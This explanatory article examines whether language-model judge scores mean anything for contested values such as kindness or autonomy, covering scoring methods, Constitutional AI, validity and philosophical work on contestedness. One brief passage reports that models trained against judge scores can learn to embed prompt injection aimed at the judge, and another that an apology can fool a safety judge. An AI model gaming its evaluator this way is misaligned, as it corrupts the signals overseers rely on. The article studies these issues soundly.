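# Whether a model judge's scores mean anything when the values being judged are contested

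## How does a language model score answers against written principles?

A judge model is a language model that scores or compares answers written by a model or a person. Developers of AI systems rely on judge models partly because human raters are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, which is a poor way to assess an open-ended reply. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of the field by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), summarizes the procedure as $R = J(C_1, \ldots, C_n)$. Here $J$ is the judge model, the $C$s are candidate responses to the same prompt, and $R$ is the result: a score for each response, a ranking, or a selection of the best.

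The formula leaves out the text that the judge model applies, which is often a set of written principles such as a constitution, a model specification or a rubric (a marking scheme). Anyone can check whether an answer obeys "reply in a single haiku". But careful people apply "be kind" or "be even-handed" differently, and there is no answer key for these principles, so it is much less clear what a 7 out of 10 for kindness measures.

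### One scoring run

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot: "My friend claims a disability benefit but works for cash. Should I report it?" That is the prompt. A developer has a model answer it four times:

- Response A sets out the options (report, talk to the friend, do nothing) with the likely consequences of each, and leaves the choice to the user.
- Response B advises the user to talk to the friend first, and to report the fraud if it continues.
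- Response C tells the user to report the friend today and explains how.
- Response D tells the user to stay out of other people's business.

The developer picks a principle, say "respect the user's autonomy", and assembles the judge's instructions from a role, the principle, the user's prompt, one candidate response and a format for the verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt that calls for a step-by-step analysis and then an integer from 1 to 10. The judge model writes out its reasoning and ends with a score, which a short program extracts. For Response C, the reasoning might note that the response gives an order and mentions no alternative, and the score is 2. The developer repeats this for the other three responses, then scores all four under a second principle, "avoid harm to others". Suppose the eight runs give the scores in the first two columns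 below. The other columns show weighted averages of the two.

| Response | Autonomy | Harm to others | Equal weights | 70% autonomy | 10% autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sets out the options | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | **7.5** | 4.5 |
| B: talk first, then report | 6 | 8 | **7.0** | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| C: report today | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 4.1 | **8.3** |
| D: stay out of it | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.1 |

The same eight scores can put any of three responses first, depending on how the two principles are weighted. If $w$ is the weight on autonomy and $1 - w$ the weight on harm, Response C wins when $w$ is below 0.2, Response B wins from there up to about 0.57, and Response A wins above that. Response D loses to A and B at every weight because both score higher on each principle. A developer could instead rank the responses by the lower of their two scores, which gives the order B, A, D, C. Small scoring errors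 can also change the result. At equal weights, one more point for Response A under "avoid harm to others" would tie it with B.

The scores in the harm column also depend on whose harm the judge counts. They fit a judge that counts the loss to taxpayers and largely ignores the friend's loss of income. A judge that put the friend first could easily reverse C and D. Each judge is applying a different reading of the principle, meaning one defensible interpretation of it as applied to a case. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a model could take "minimize harm" to cover physical harm alone or emotional and reputational harm as well.

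*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes an evaluation at OpenAI based on the company's Model Spec, its public account of how its models should behave. The evaluation tests 225 clauses of the Spec with 596 prompts. In one prompt, the developer's instructions cast the model as "HaikuBot", which must always reply with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the Model Spec, the conversation and a short rubric, which in this case counts anything except a single haiku as non-compliant. It returns a score from 1 to 7 with a rationale. Guo and Wolfe draw five scores for each response and take the median. They count 6 or 7 as compliant and anything lower as non-compliant, and the published result keeps only that distinction.

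The team also tested the rubrics beforehand. People labelled hypothetical responses as compliant or not, and the team compared those labels with the rubric's verdicts. Where the two disagreed, a reviewer checked whether the mistake was in the rubric, the grader's interpretation of it, or the human label.

### Pointwise, pairwise and rubric scoring

The benefit-fraud run used pointwise scoring, in which the judge model grades each response by itself. In pairwise scoring, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses, so four responses make six pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise scoring needs only one run per response, but it can miss small differences, and its scores are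 likely to shift more when a developer changes the judge model. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise judging is central to collecting preferences, while pointwise scoring suits work that needs an absolute mark, such as rubric-based grading and feedback to students.

In pairwise scoring, the order of the two responses can change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped their order, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict.

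Rubric scoring splits the judgement into small items. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that draw on several kinds of thinking at once, uses items that each cover exactly one aspect of the ideal response. The judge marks each item as met or unmet, or gives partial credit, and items can add or subtract points. A rubric for the benefit-fraud prompt might add a point for naming at least two options and subtract one for giving an order without a reason. A judge model can apply such items far more easily than "respect the user's autonomy". But whoever writes the rubric has to make the hard part of the judgement, which is deciding that respect for autonomy consists of naming options.

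### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of the scores is to choose the best of several answers. A system generates four answers, scores them and sends the user the highest-scoring one. In the example, that could be A, B or C, depending on a weight the user never sees.

Developers and outside researchers also check whether models comply with a specification. *SpecEval* (2025) did this for 16 models. The judge model received one statement at a time from a developer's published specification, with examples of adherence and violation, and answered yes or no on whether the model had complied. When the judge, the model being judged and the specification all came from the same company, Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. Averaging over judges from all three companies gave similar figures.

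Researchers can compare models by adding up such verdicts. Guo and Wolfe report that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. They warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the total does not weight prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. Breaking a rule about haiku therefore lowers the score as much as any other failure.

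The use with the largest consequences is training, where the scores shape the next model. It is also where judging by written principle began.

### Constitutional AI and current practice

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. Until then, developers who wanted a harmless assistant typically paid people to compare tens of thousands of pairs of responses. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but used a language model to produce all the labels for harmlessness.

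In the feedback stage of their method, an assistant model writes two responses to a prompt designed to provoke bad behaviour. A second model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, the two responses as options (A) and (B), and one principle drawn at random from a list of 16. One principle asks for the less harmful response, the one more likely to come from "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person". The text ends with "The answer is:", and the researchers record the probability the feedback model assigns to each option as the continuation. These two probabilities, for example 0.8 for (A) and 0.2 for (B), are the label.

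The researchers combined 182,831 comparisons of this kind with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and used them to train a separate preference model that can score any single response. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant so that its responses scored higher.

Bai and colleagues found by trial and error that probabilities worked much better as training labels than all-or-nothing judgements. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering, it put nearly all the probability on one option, and the assistant trained on those labels learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers therefore forced the probabilities into the range from 40 to 60%, which means the strength of the preferences in the training data was partly their choice. Too much training against the scores made some assistants overly harsh or led them to tell people "you are valid,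 valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. Bai and colleagues say they chose the 16 principles in an ad hoc way, for research.

Anthropic has since moved away from a list. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude that explains the values it wants and the reasons for them. The company said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. People are still involved in the process, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, lists preference selection among the tasks of its crowd workers.

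The company also scores finished models against the constitution. *Constitutional Adherence*, an outside summary of its tests on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an investigator model that builds scenarios where following the constitution means acting differently from a generic well-behaved model. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each transcript from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions, including honesty, harm avoidance and "overall spirit". By July, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 5 scored "particularly high" on adherence to the constitution.

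A model trained against a judge's scores may produce responses that contain prompt injection, meaning text that poses as an instruction to the judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which covers tasks whose answers nobody can check, reports such patterns in preliminary experiments. Its judge prompt, which uses a scale from 0 to 9, therefore includes explicit rules against prompt injection.

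### Ground truth, reliability and validity

Ground truth is a correct label for an item, established independently of the judge under test. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a customer buys five books at \$20, three at \$30 and two at \$45, for a total of \$280. One chatbot answered \$115 and another \$295. GPT-4, acting as judge, said \$295 was correct, although it answered \$280 when given only the question. Simple arithmetic shows that the judge was wrong, but no calculation can settle whether Response A or Response B gives better advice about the friend.

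Reliability is how consistent scores stay when the judge, the sample or the wording changes in ways that should not matter. To check it, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, ran the same judge model three times on the same answers and then ran five other judge models on them.

Validity is how far scores measure what their users say they measure. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each one with a reworded copy of the same list. Two of their three judge models, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, rated the padded version higher for 91% of the answers. A judge that did this every time would be perfectly reliable, but its "quality" score would partly measure length.

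Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that random error lowers reliability and systematic error lowers validity. They find that research on judge models has concentrated on reliability. Early arguments for the judges' validity relied mainly on correlation with human ratings, but Chehbouni and colleagues object that those ratings often came from vague instructions and shifting definitions.

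Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (one rises as the other falls) through 0 (no such relation) to 1. A judge that always gives two points more than a human rater has a correlation of 1 with that rater, even though their scores never match.

### The MT-Bench result of 2023

The best-known early evidence for judge models is about how often they agree with people. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. There are ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. One example is a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, followed by a request to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared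 the answers in pairs.

GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on 85% of comparisons, and the raters agreed with one another on 81%. Those figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. These exclusions reduced the number of votes for comparing GPT-4 with the raters by more than a third, from 1,343 to 859. When the excluded votes were counted as ties, agreement on the first question of each pair was 66% between GPT-4 and the raters and 63% among the raters.

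Cohen's kappa corrects agreement rates for chance. The formula is $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If every verdict is equally likely by chance, the kappa between GPT-4 and people is about 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them.

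Agreement also rose with the gap in strength between the two models, from about 70% when they were similar to nearly 100% when one was much stronger. The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training as an assistant.

None of the eight categories covers moral advice or political balance. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study "largely neglects safety" and combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single verdict. When raters disagreed with GPT-4 and were shown its judgement, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their own choice in only 34%. So raters often kept their own verdict even though they considered GPT-4's reasonable.

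## What separates a checkable answer from a contested value judgement?

A criterion is checkable when competent people accept a procedure that settles the verdict, such as a proof, a test or a source. It is contested when informed, careful people apply it differently because their values or their readings of it differ. Someone who adds up a bookshop bill wrongly will normally change their answer once they see the correct addition, but the MT-Bench raters who stuck to their verdicts were not being irrational.

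The philosopher W. B. Gallie drew a similar distinction in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), using a picture as his example. People who disagree about whether the picture was painted in oils or tempera agree on what those words mean, and a laboratory can test the paint. But they may agree on every fact about the canvas and still disagree about whether it is a work of art.

Most criteria fall somewhere between checkable and contested. Even "reply in a single haiku" leaves a little room for argument, since "fire" has one syllable for some speakers and two for others. Anyone can follow the links to see whether a response supports its claims with sources, but someone has to decide whether the sources are good enough. "Be kind" has plenty of easy cases. For example, a reply that mocks a user for crying at a funeral is unkind on any sensible reading. The same principle can therefore be nearly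 checkable on one set of prompts and heavily contested on another. A rough measure of how contested it is on a given set is how much raters still disagree once they have the same facts and definitions, and time to correct their mistakes.

### Four sources of disagreement

Response C in the benefit-fraud example tells the user to report the friend today. Under "avoid harm to others", one rater could give it 9 and another 3.

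The rater who gave a 3 may have made an error, perhaps by misreading the response as advice to confront the friend in public. Showing the rater the relevant text should correct that.

Raters may also disagree because a word is ambiguous. "Harm", for example, has several distinct meanings. A rater who thinks of it as physical injury will see little harm in a report to a benefits office, while one who counts distress and damage to reputation will see a lot. A definition in the rubric can end this disagreement if both raters accept it.

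Vagueness is different, because a vague word has one meaning with an unclear boundary. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of "tall", since there is no particular height at which a person becomes tall. Suppose both raters agree to count only serious financial losses, and the friend stands to lose a tenth of their income. More facts will not settle whether that loss is serious. The developer can set a cut-off, which will be somewhat arbitrary but often good enough. Many words have both problems. Once a developer has decided that "harm" means emotional harm, it is still unclear how much distress counts.

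Finally, the raters' values may conflict. Two raters could interpret the words the same way, agree on the facts and accept the same cut-off, but still disagree because one gives strangers' losses the same weight as a friend's and the other thinks people owe more to their friends. A new definition of "harm" would not settle this, since whichever rater disagreed with it would object that it omits something important.

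A developer who sees only scores of 9 and 3 cannot tell these cases apart, but can learn a good deal by removing the causes of disagreement one at a time. Suppose raters disagree on 40% of responses at first, 30% after correcting their mistakes, 18% after receiving a definition and 12% after receiving a cut-off. Conflicting values may account for more than the remaining 12%, because some raters may follow the definition while thinking it wrong. In that case, part of the fall from 30% to 18% comes from raters complying with the definition rather than agreeing with it.

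### Essentially contested concepts

Gallie wanted to explain why some disputes over words go on indefinitely even though the people involved are neither confused nor stupid. He imagined a championship in a bowling game like skittles, with no points and no official judges. The title belongs to whichever team plays best. One team relies on speed, another on direction, and others on height, swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call their team the champions and can point to real merits in its play, but there is no general principle for deciding whether a very fast team has played better than a very accurate one.

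He called a concept essentially contested if it meets seven conditions, more or less closely:

1. It expresses approval of some achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can rank those parts in different orders of importance.
4. What counts as achieving it can change with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others use the concept differently, and has some appreciation of their criteria.
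6. All sides trace the concept back to a model whose authority they accept, which he called an exemplar.
7. It is plausible that competition between the sides helps to sustain or develop what was good in the exemplar.

Democracy was one of Gallie's main examples. It can mean primarily that a majority can choose and remove governments, that all citizens have an equal chance of reaching political office, or that citizens take a continuous part in political life. Its exemplar is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. Gallie was much less sure that democracy met the seventh condition, and conceded that rivalry over the word might do more to inflame conflicts than to improve democracy.

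"Kind" meets at least the first four conditions. It is a term of praise, and it covers warmth, honesty and practical help. People rank these differently, and how much of each is needed depends on the situation. It is less clear whether kindness has an exemplar, because most people could name someone they consider exemplary, but they would not all name the same person.

One could object that such disputes just involve two concepts that share a word. Perhaps supporters of the fast team want a prize for speed and supporters of the accurate team want one for accuracy, and they could have both. Gallie's answer rests on the exemplar, because all the teams are trying to play the same game well. Developers could similarly split a single kindness score into separate scores for warmth and candour. If the raters stop arguing, the word was probably ambiguous. If they still argue about which response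 is kinder overall, Gallie's account fits better.

He also expected readers to object that defending endless arguments meant abandoning reason. He replied that evidence can have force even for people it doesn't convert. A brilliant performance by the fast team might win over a wavering supporter of a rival and persuade the rival's loyal supporters that their own team needs to improve. So people who disagree about kindness can still give better or worse reasons, and a judge model's reasoning about kindness can still contain plain mistakes.

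Later critics have worried more about how freely people use the label. Karklina (2022), discussing human dignity in international law, repeats Jeremy Waldron's remark that the idea of an essentially contested concept "has run wild" since 1956. She notes that lawyers may be tempted to call dignity essentially contested because this relieves them of the pressure to define it. Rubric writers face a similar temptation. Even if people disagree about the nature of harm, a rubric for harmlessness should still say whether it covers questions about medicine doses. Clarke, cited in the encyclopedia article *Essentially contested concept*, distinguished "contested" from "contestable". Calling a concept contested only means that people are disputing it, and their reasons may have little to do with the concept itself. By the same reasoning, a split among raters is weak evidence that a criterion is contested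 in Gallie's sense.

Whoever fixes the meaning of a contested concept gains some power over everyone who uses it. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, legislators and courts must publicly justify doing this. A judge model that returns one score settles on one reading without any such justification, which they call ambiguity collapse.

### What a score could be a score of

Suppose a judge model gives Response C a score of 2 out of 10 for respecting the user's autonomy. Whether that score is wrong depends on what it is meant to measure, which could be any of at least four things.

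The target could be a moral fact about how far the response really respects autonomy, whatever anyone thinks. Moral realists believe that there are facts of this kind. A realist can say that the score of 2 is wrong even if every person and every model agrees with it. A realist can also say that there is a right answer even though nobody can supply an answer key, just as there was an exact number of fish in Lake Victoria at noon on 1 January 1900, though no one will ever know it.

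Evidence about a moral fact is indirect. If the judge gives the response 2 when the friend's name is Ahmed and 6 when it is Andrew, at least one score is wrong, because the name makes no moral difference here. Researchers can also look for false factual assumptions in the judge's reasoning, or for conflicts with verdicts that almost everyone is confident about. These checks can show that some scores are mistaken, but not what the right scores would be.

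Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of people's attitudes or standpoints, so for them this target does not exist. They can still think some scores are worse than others, because a score can depend on a false belief, contradict the judge's other scores or misapply the values it is meant to express. Gallie disagreed with the "attitude-moralists" of his day, who held that the only significant content of a moral dispute was its empirically testable facts. He granted that many disputes stem from differences of attitude that logic cannot justify, but maintained that a change of mind could still be more or less rational. A developer can avoid this argument by choosing one of the other three targets.

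**The judgement of a named population.** The 2 might be a prediction of what adults in Canada would say, or nurses, or the chatbot's users. It is then wrong if those people would give a different score, and a survey can show this. Suppose 400 randomly chosen members of the population rate the response, with a mean of 5.1 and a standard deviation of 2.5. The standard error is $2.5/\sqrt{400} = 0.125$, which gives a 95% interval from about 4.9 to 5.3, so a score of 2 is a poor estimate of the mean. (The mean may itself describe hardly anyone, if half the population would say 2 and the other half 8. And some people might have accepted several ratings as reasonable, though the survey made them pick one.)

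The population needs to be named because results from one group may not hold for another. The MT-Bench agreement figures, for example, come mostly from graduate students. Matching a population's judgements also does not show that a score is morally right. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad note that technical proposals often assume AI systems should follow human preferences. They find it "far from obvious" that this is the right aim, because humanity includes sociopaths and sadists.

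A judge's score can be checked against what the principle's author meant. Perhaps the author wrote "respect the user's autonomy" to stop chatbots from withholding information, and never meant to penalize direct advice. In that case the judge's score of 2 is wrong, even if most of the public would agree with it. Drafts, worked examples, or the author's own labels for test cases the judge hasn't seen would be evidence of what the author meant. OpenAI's check of its Model Spec rubrics against human labels came fairly close to testing whether scores match the author's meaning.

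Authors do not foresee every case, and a document with several authors may have several intentions behind it. Under Gallie's fourth condition, a person's proper use of an open concept in one situation is not a sure guide to their next use of it. If the author never thought about cases like the friend's, there may be no intention for the score to match, and asking the author now would produce a new decision.

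**The judge's own view.** The target here is the judge model's stable tendency to favour some responses over others, whether or not that counts as a view. The score of 2 is wrong if it came from an unlucky sample, an accident of wording or a bug in the program that extracts the score. Researchers can check this by running the judge many times, rephrasing the instructions, and comparing its scores with the advice the same model gives when a user asks it about the friend. People's opinions have no bearing on whether the score is right. This target makes sense for studying a model's values, but it gives a developer no reason to think that a high-scoring response respects autonomy.

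The same score of 2 could match what the author intended, if the author wanted to penalize orders of any kind, and still be about three points too low as a measure of what the surveyed population thinks. If the developer publishes only "autonomy: 2 out of 10", readers can't tell which evidence would count against the score.

### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Scoring responses from 1 to 10 assumes that any two of them stand in one of three relations: the first is better, the second is better, or they are equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, argues that values often don't work like this. Her best-known argument, the small-improvement argument, can start with a choice of dessert:

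1. You taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you.
2. The pie tastes better with whipped cream than without.
3. The pie with cream still does not taste better to you than the sorbet.
4. So the plain pie and the sorbet are not equally tasty. If they were, anything tastier than the pie would also be tastier than the sorbet.
5. So the plain pie is neither better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equally good.

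Chang uses taste because it is hard to claim that you don't know what tastes better to you. She also rejects the explanation that the two desserts lack a common unit of value, since a lifetime's achievement plainly contributes more to a person's well-being than a slice of pie, even though no unit measures both. She doesn't think the desserts are impossible to compare either, because people seem able to make hard choices rationally, such as between careers. She argues instead that the desserts are "on a par", meaning that they have a real difference in value that favours neither one. A teacher who gives two very different essays a B may think the same about them.

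The benefit-fraud scores can produce this pattern too. Response A scored 9 for autonomy and 4 for avoiding harm, and Response B scored 6 and 8. Let Response A+ be Response A with an added line about where the friend could get free benefits advice, which raises its score for avoiding harm to 5. If $w$ is the weight on autonomy, A+ beats A at every weight below 1, but it beats B only when $w$ is above 0.5. If every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is defensible, then neither A nor A+ is better or worse than B across the whole range.

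No single numerical scale can represent this fully. Suppose a function $f$ gives each response a number, so that $f(X) > f(Y)$ exactly when $X$ is better than $Y$. Neither A nor B is better, so $f(A) = f(B)$. A+ is better than A, so $f(A+) > f(A)$. It follows that $f(A+) > f(B)$, which would mean that A+ is better than B, when it is not. Andersson and Herlitz draw the same conclusion about real numbers in the introduction to their collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022). A weaker scale could still give better responses higher numbers, as long as a higher number did not always mean a better response. For example, it could give A 7.0, B 7.2 and A+ 7.4. The gap between A and A+ would then be informative, but B's place between them would not show that B is better than A or worse than A+.

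The main reply to Chang is that the comparison is only vague, and she says most philosophers who write about these cases prefer some version of this reply. John Broome defends one in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, using the relation "redder than". Some purples are definitely less red than a given reddish orange, some reds are definitely redder, and some colours in between are borderline. On the theory of vagueness he adopts, a vague term can be made exact in many ways, called sharpenings, and a claim is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. Each weight between 0.3 and 0.7 can serve as a sharpening of "better". "A is better than B" is then true on some sharpenings and false on others, so neither definitely true nor definitely false. That undermines steps 1 and 3, which need "not better" to be simply true. On any one sharpening, exactly one of the three ordinary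 relations holds.

Broome once made a more ambitious argument that would have ruled out parity. Under his "collapsing principle", if X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better. Luke Elson found a counterexample involving a traveller who only cares whether a country is large, and Broome now accepts that the principle is not always true. He puts more weight on a case adapted from Sartre, in which a student in wartime France must either stay with his mother or join the Free French in Britain. The student turns down a fairly safe route and stays, then accepts a more dangerous one the next day. If the comparison is vague, then on every sharpening at least one of these choices was wrong, which Broome thinks is the correct verdict. Chang disagrees in the next chapter, because she thinks a rational person can change direction in life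 even if they lose something by it.

Chang's other objection is about stipulating an answer. If a man is borderline bald, we can decide to call him bald, and that settles the question. If you are torn between investment banking and interior design, you can declare banking the better career, but the question remains as open as before. Chang considers whether a defender of vagueness could borrow Gallie's idea and say that value comparisons always remain open to debate. She replies that vagueness would then no longer be part of the explanation.

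Chang's positive case for parity also has problems. Part of it is a "chaining" argument about a novelist and a poet who seem hard to rank. If we make the novelist slightly worse, over and over, the result is eventually clearly worse than the poet and therefore comparable with the poet. Chang argues that no single small step could make the difference between comparable and incomparable, so the original novelist must have been comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "is comparable with" is vague. If so, the argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which someone takes grains from a heap one at a time and concludes that a single grain is still a heap.

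Philosophers have not settled this dispute, and the two sides have different implications for a judge's scale. If the comparison is vague, each way of making it precise has its own numerical scale, and a single score reflects only one of them. A range would be more informative. With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, A scores from 5.5 to 7.5 and B from 6.6 to 7.4. But ranges also lose information, since A+ scores from 6.2 to 7.8, which overlaps heavily with A's range even though A+ is better at every one of those weights. If Chang is right, no choice of weights will capture one of the relations between answers, and a pairwise judge needs a fourth verdict besides better, worse and tied. She applies the point directly to AI in an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), saying that better, worse and equal may suit lengths and weights but do not suit values.

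Developers can test whether a tie means two responses are equally good without taking a side themselves. After a judge declares a tie, developers can make one response slightly but clearly better and run the comparison again. If the two were equally good, the improved response should now win. A second tie suggests either that they were never equal or that the judge can't detect the improvement. Developers can check the latter by having the judge compare the improved response with its original.

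### Construct validity

Scores may not track their chosen target. Social scientists have long had this problem with things like anxiety or political freedom, which no instrument can measure directly. They call these things constructs, and construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures the construct it is meant to measure.

Chehbouni and colleagues apply this idea to judge models, using a four-level framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. For kindness, the background concept is everything people mean by the word. The systematized concept is the definition a researcher adopts, the measure is the judge model with its prompt and scale, and the scores are its output. Most of the argument over a contested criterion is about the step from the first level to the second. A judge might be excellent at detecting whether a response acknowledges the user's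 feelings, but people could still reasonably deny that this is kindness.

They take seven aspects of construct validity from earlier work by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach. For a kindness score, the questions would be roughly these:

| Aspect | Question |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover every relevant part of kindness, including honesty about bad news? |
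| Convergent validity | Do the scores correlate with an accepted measure of kindness? |
| Discriminant validity | Do the scores also respond to something else, such as length? |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict related things, such as whether users feel supported? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do they fit what is already known, for instance that insults are unkind? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when developers use the scores? |

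In these terms, the early correlations between judge models and human raters are convergent evidence, and they are only as good as the ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of SummEval, a widely used collection of rated summaries. The original raters looked at five summaries together and scored each from 1 to 5 for fluency, which their instructions defined as whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Of three later papers that tested judge models on fluency, one substituted its own definition and a scale from 1 to 3. Another kept the definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. The third gave no definition. A correlation between such scores and the original ratings is hard to interpret, even though fluency is much less contested than kindness. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that correlations can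 look artificially high when the human raters are very uncertain, and such uncertainty is likely to be common with contested criteria.

On discriminant validity, Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which judge models followed their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and mixed up criteria such as fluency and relevance. In another study, adding an apology to unsafe text could lead a safety judge to classify it as harmless. Face validity is the easiest test for a judge model to pass, because its explanations usually read well even when the verdict is wrong. Chehbouni and colleagues discuss studies of these explanations, but none tested whether the explanations reflected how the model reached its score.

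Their position paper relies on a selective reading of frequently cited work, so it is better evidence of gaps in the case for judge models than of how often the judges fail. The available tests also depend on what the scores are meant to measure. A survey can supply convergent evidence about a population's judgement. There is no accepted measure of moral facts to correlate scores with, so researchers who want to measure them have to rely more on discriminant and hypothesis tests, such as changing the friend's name or adding an insult.

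Chehbouni and colleagues are especially wary of using judge models to label hate speech, where people disagree a lot and judge models tend to agree with one another more than people do. If the aim is to record how a population sees hate speech, the disagreement is part of the data, and labels that leave it out have lower content validity, even though researchers often treat high agreement as a sign of good labels.

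## Do judge models follow human judgement less closely when nothing can be checked?

Good judge models agree with people about as well as people agree with one another when there is an answer to check, but they tend to fall short of that on less checkable criteria. The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because the criteria researchers call "subjective" are often not very contested, and partly because several studies compare judges and people on unequal terms.

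### With a reference answer

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judge models on a task that leaves little room for differences in values. Each judge received a question, a system's answer and a reference answer, and scored how well the two answers matched. The 1,994 items came from six datasets, including reading comprehension, technical support and company documents. Three experts scored every item as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.801.

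Half of the judges, 27 of 54, reached the top tier. A judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score. Its average kappa with the individual experts then had to be close to, or above, the experts' kappa with one another. "Close" meant within one standard deviation of the experts' kappas, which is an unreliable threshold because three experts form only three pairs. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest average kappa with the experts, at 0.813, and the twentieth judge on the list had 0.765.

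The other 27 judges missed the top tier, so a reference answer does not make every model a good judge. The experts trained on model examples and had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot before they could continue, so their high agreement partly reflects how the company selected and trained them. People rating kindness are rarely screened and trained this way.

### Comparing judges and people three ways

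The most detailed evidence on less checkable criteria comes from *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), which studied 42 judge models. Fifteen were off-the-shelf, and the other 27 were variants made by further training or by adding examples to the prompt. The judges scored answers in Indian languages on two benchmarks. The first contains health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The second covers health, finance and everyday life in eight languages. Only five of the judges scored the second benchmark, but it is more informative because three people independently rated each of its 1,182 answers, which shows how far people agree with one another.

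Model judges and people scored these answers on three rubrics. "Task quality" is whether an answer meets the requirements of the task, which Mukherjee and colleagues treat as verifiable. "Linguistic acceptability" is whether it is grammatical and natural to a native speaker, and "hallucinations" is whether it contains unsupported content. The table shows the average correlation between two judges, between a judge and a person, and between two people.

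| Rubric | Judge–judge | Judge–human | Human–human | Judge–human as a share of human–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |

Two model judges agree about linguistic acceptability as much as two people do, but a model judge and a person agree much less. A developer who checked only whether the judges agreed with each other could easily conclude that they were as good as human raters.

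Random error does not explain this pattern. If judges and people were all tracking the same quality with independent errors, the judge–human correlation would be about $\sqrt{r_{JJ} \times r_{HH}}$, where $r_{JJ}$ is the correlation between judges and $r_{HH}$ the correlation between people. For linguistic acceptability that is $\sqrt{0.356 \times 0.357} \approx 0.36$, but the observed correlation is 0.207, or 58% of that. The same calculation gives 67% for hallucinations and 83% for task quality. Each percentage is an estimate of the correlation between the judges' shared view and people's shared view if individual errors averaged out. Judges are therefore much closer to people on task quality, but there is still a gap.

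Mukherjee and colleagues used a version of kappa that counts differences in how harshly raters score and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. On this measure, agreement between judge models and humans fell to 73% of the human–human level for task quality, 52% for linguistic acceptability and 56% for hallucinations.

### Why the reference has to match

Each correlation in the table compares one rater with one other rater. Researchers often compare a judge with the average of several people instead. This raises the judge's correlation, because averaging cancels some of the people's individual errors.

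The size of the advantage is easy to work out. Suppose $k$ people's scores are equally spread out, correlate with one another at $r_{HH}$, and correlate with the judge at $r_{JH}$. The judge's correlation with the people's average is then

$$r_{JH}\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r_{HH}}}$$

For task quality, with three people and $r_{HH} = 0.474$, the square root is about 1.24. That raises the judge's correlation from 0.418 to 0.519, the figure Mukherjee and colleagues found when they made this comparison. Because 0.519 is higher than the human–human figure of 0.474, it could easily be misread as showing that the judges outperformed the people.

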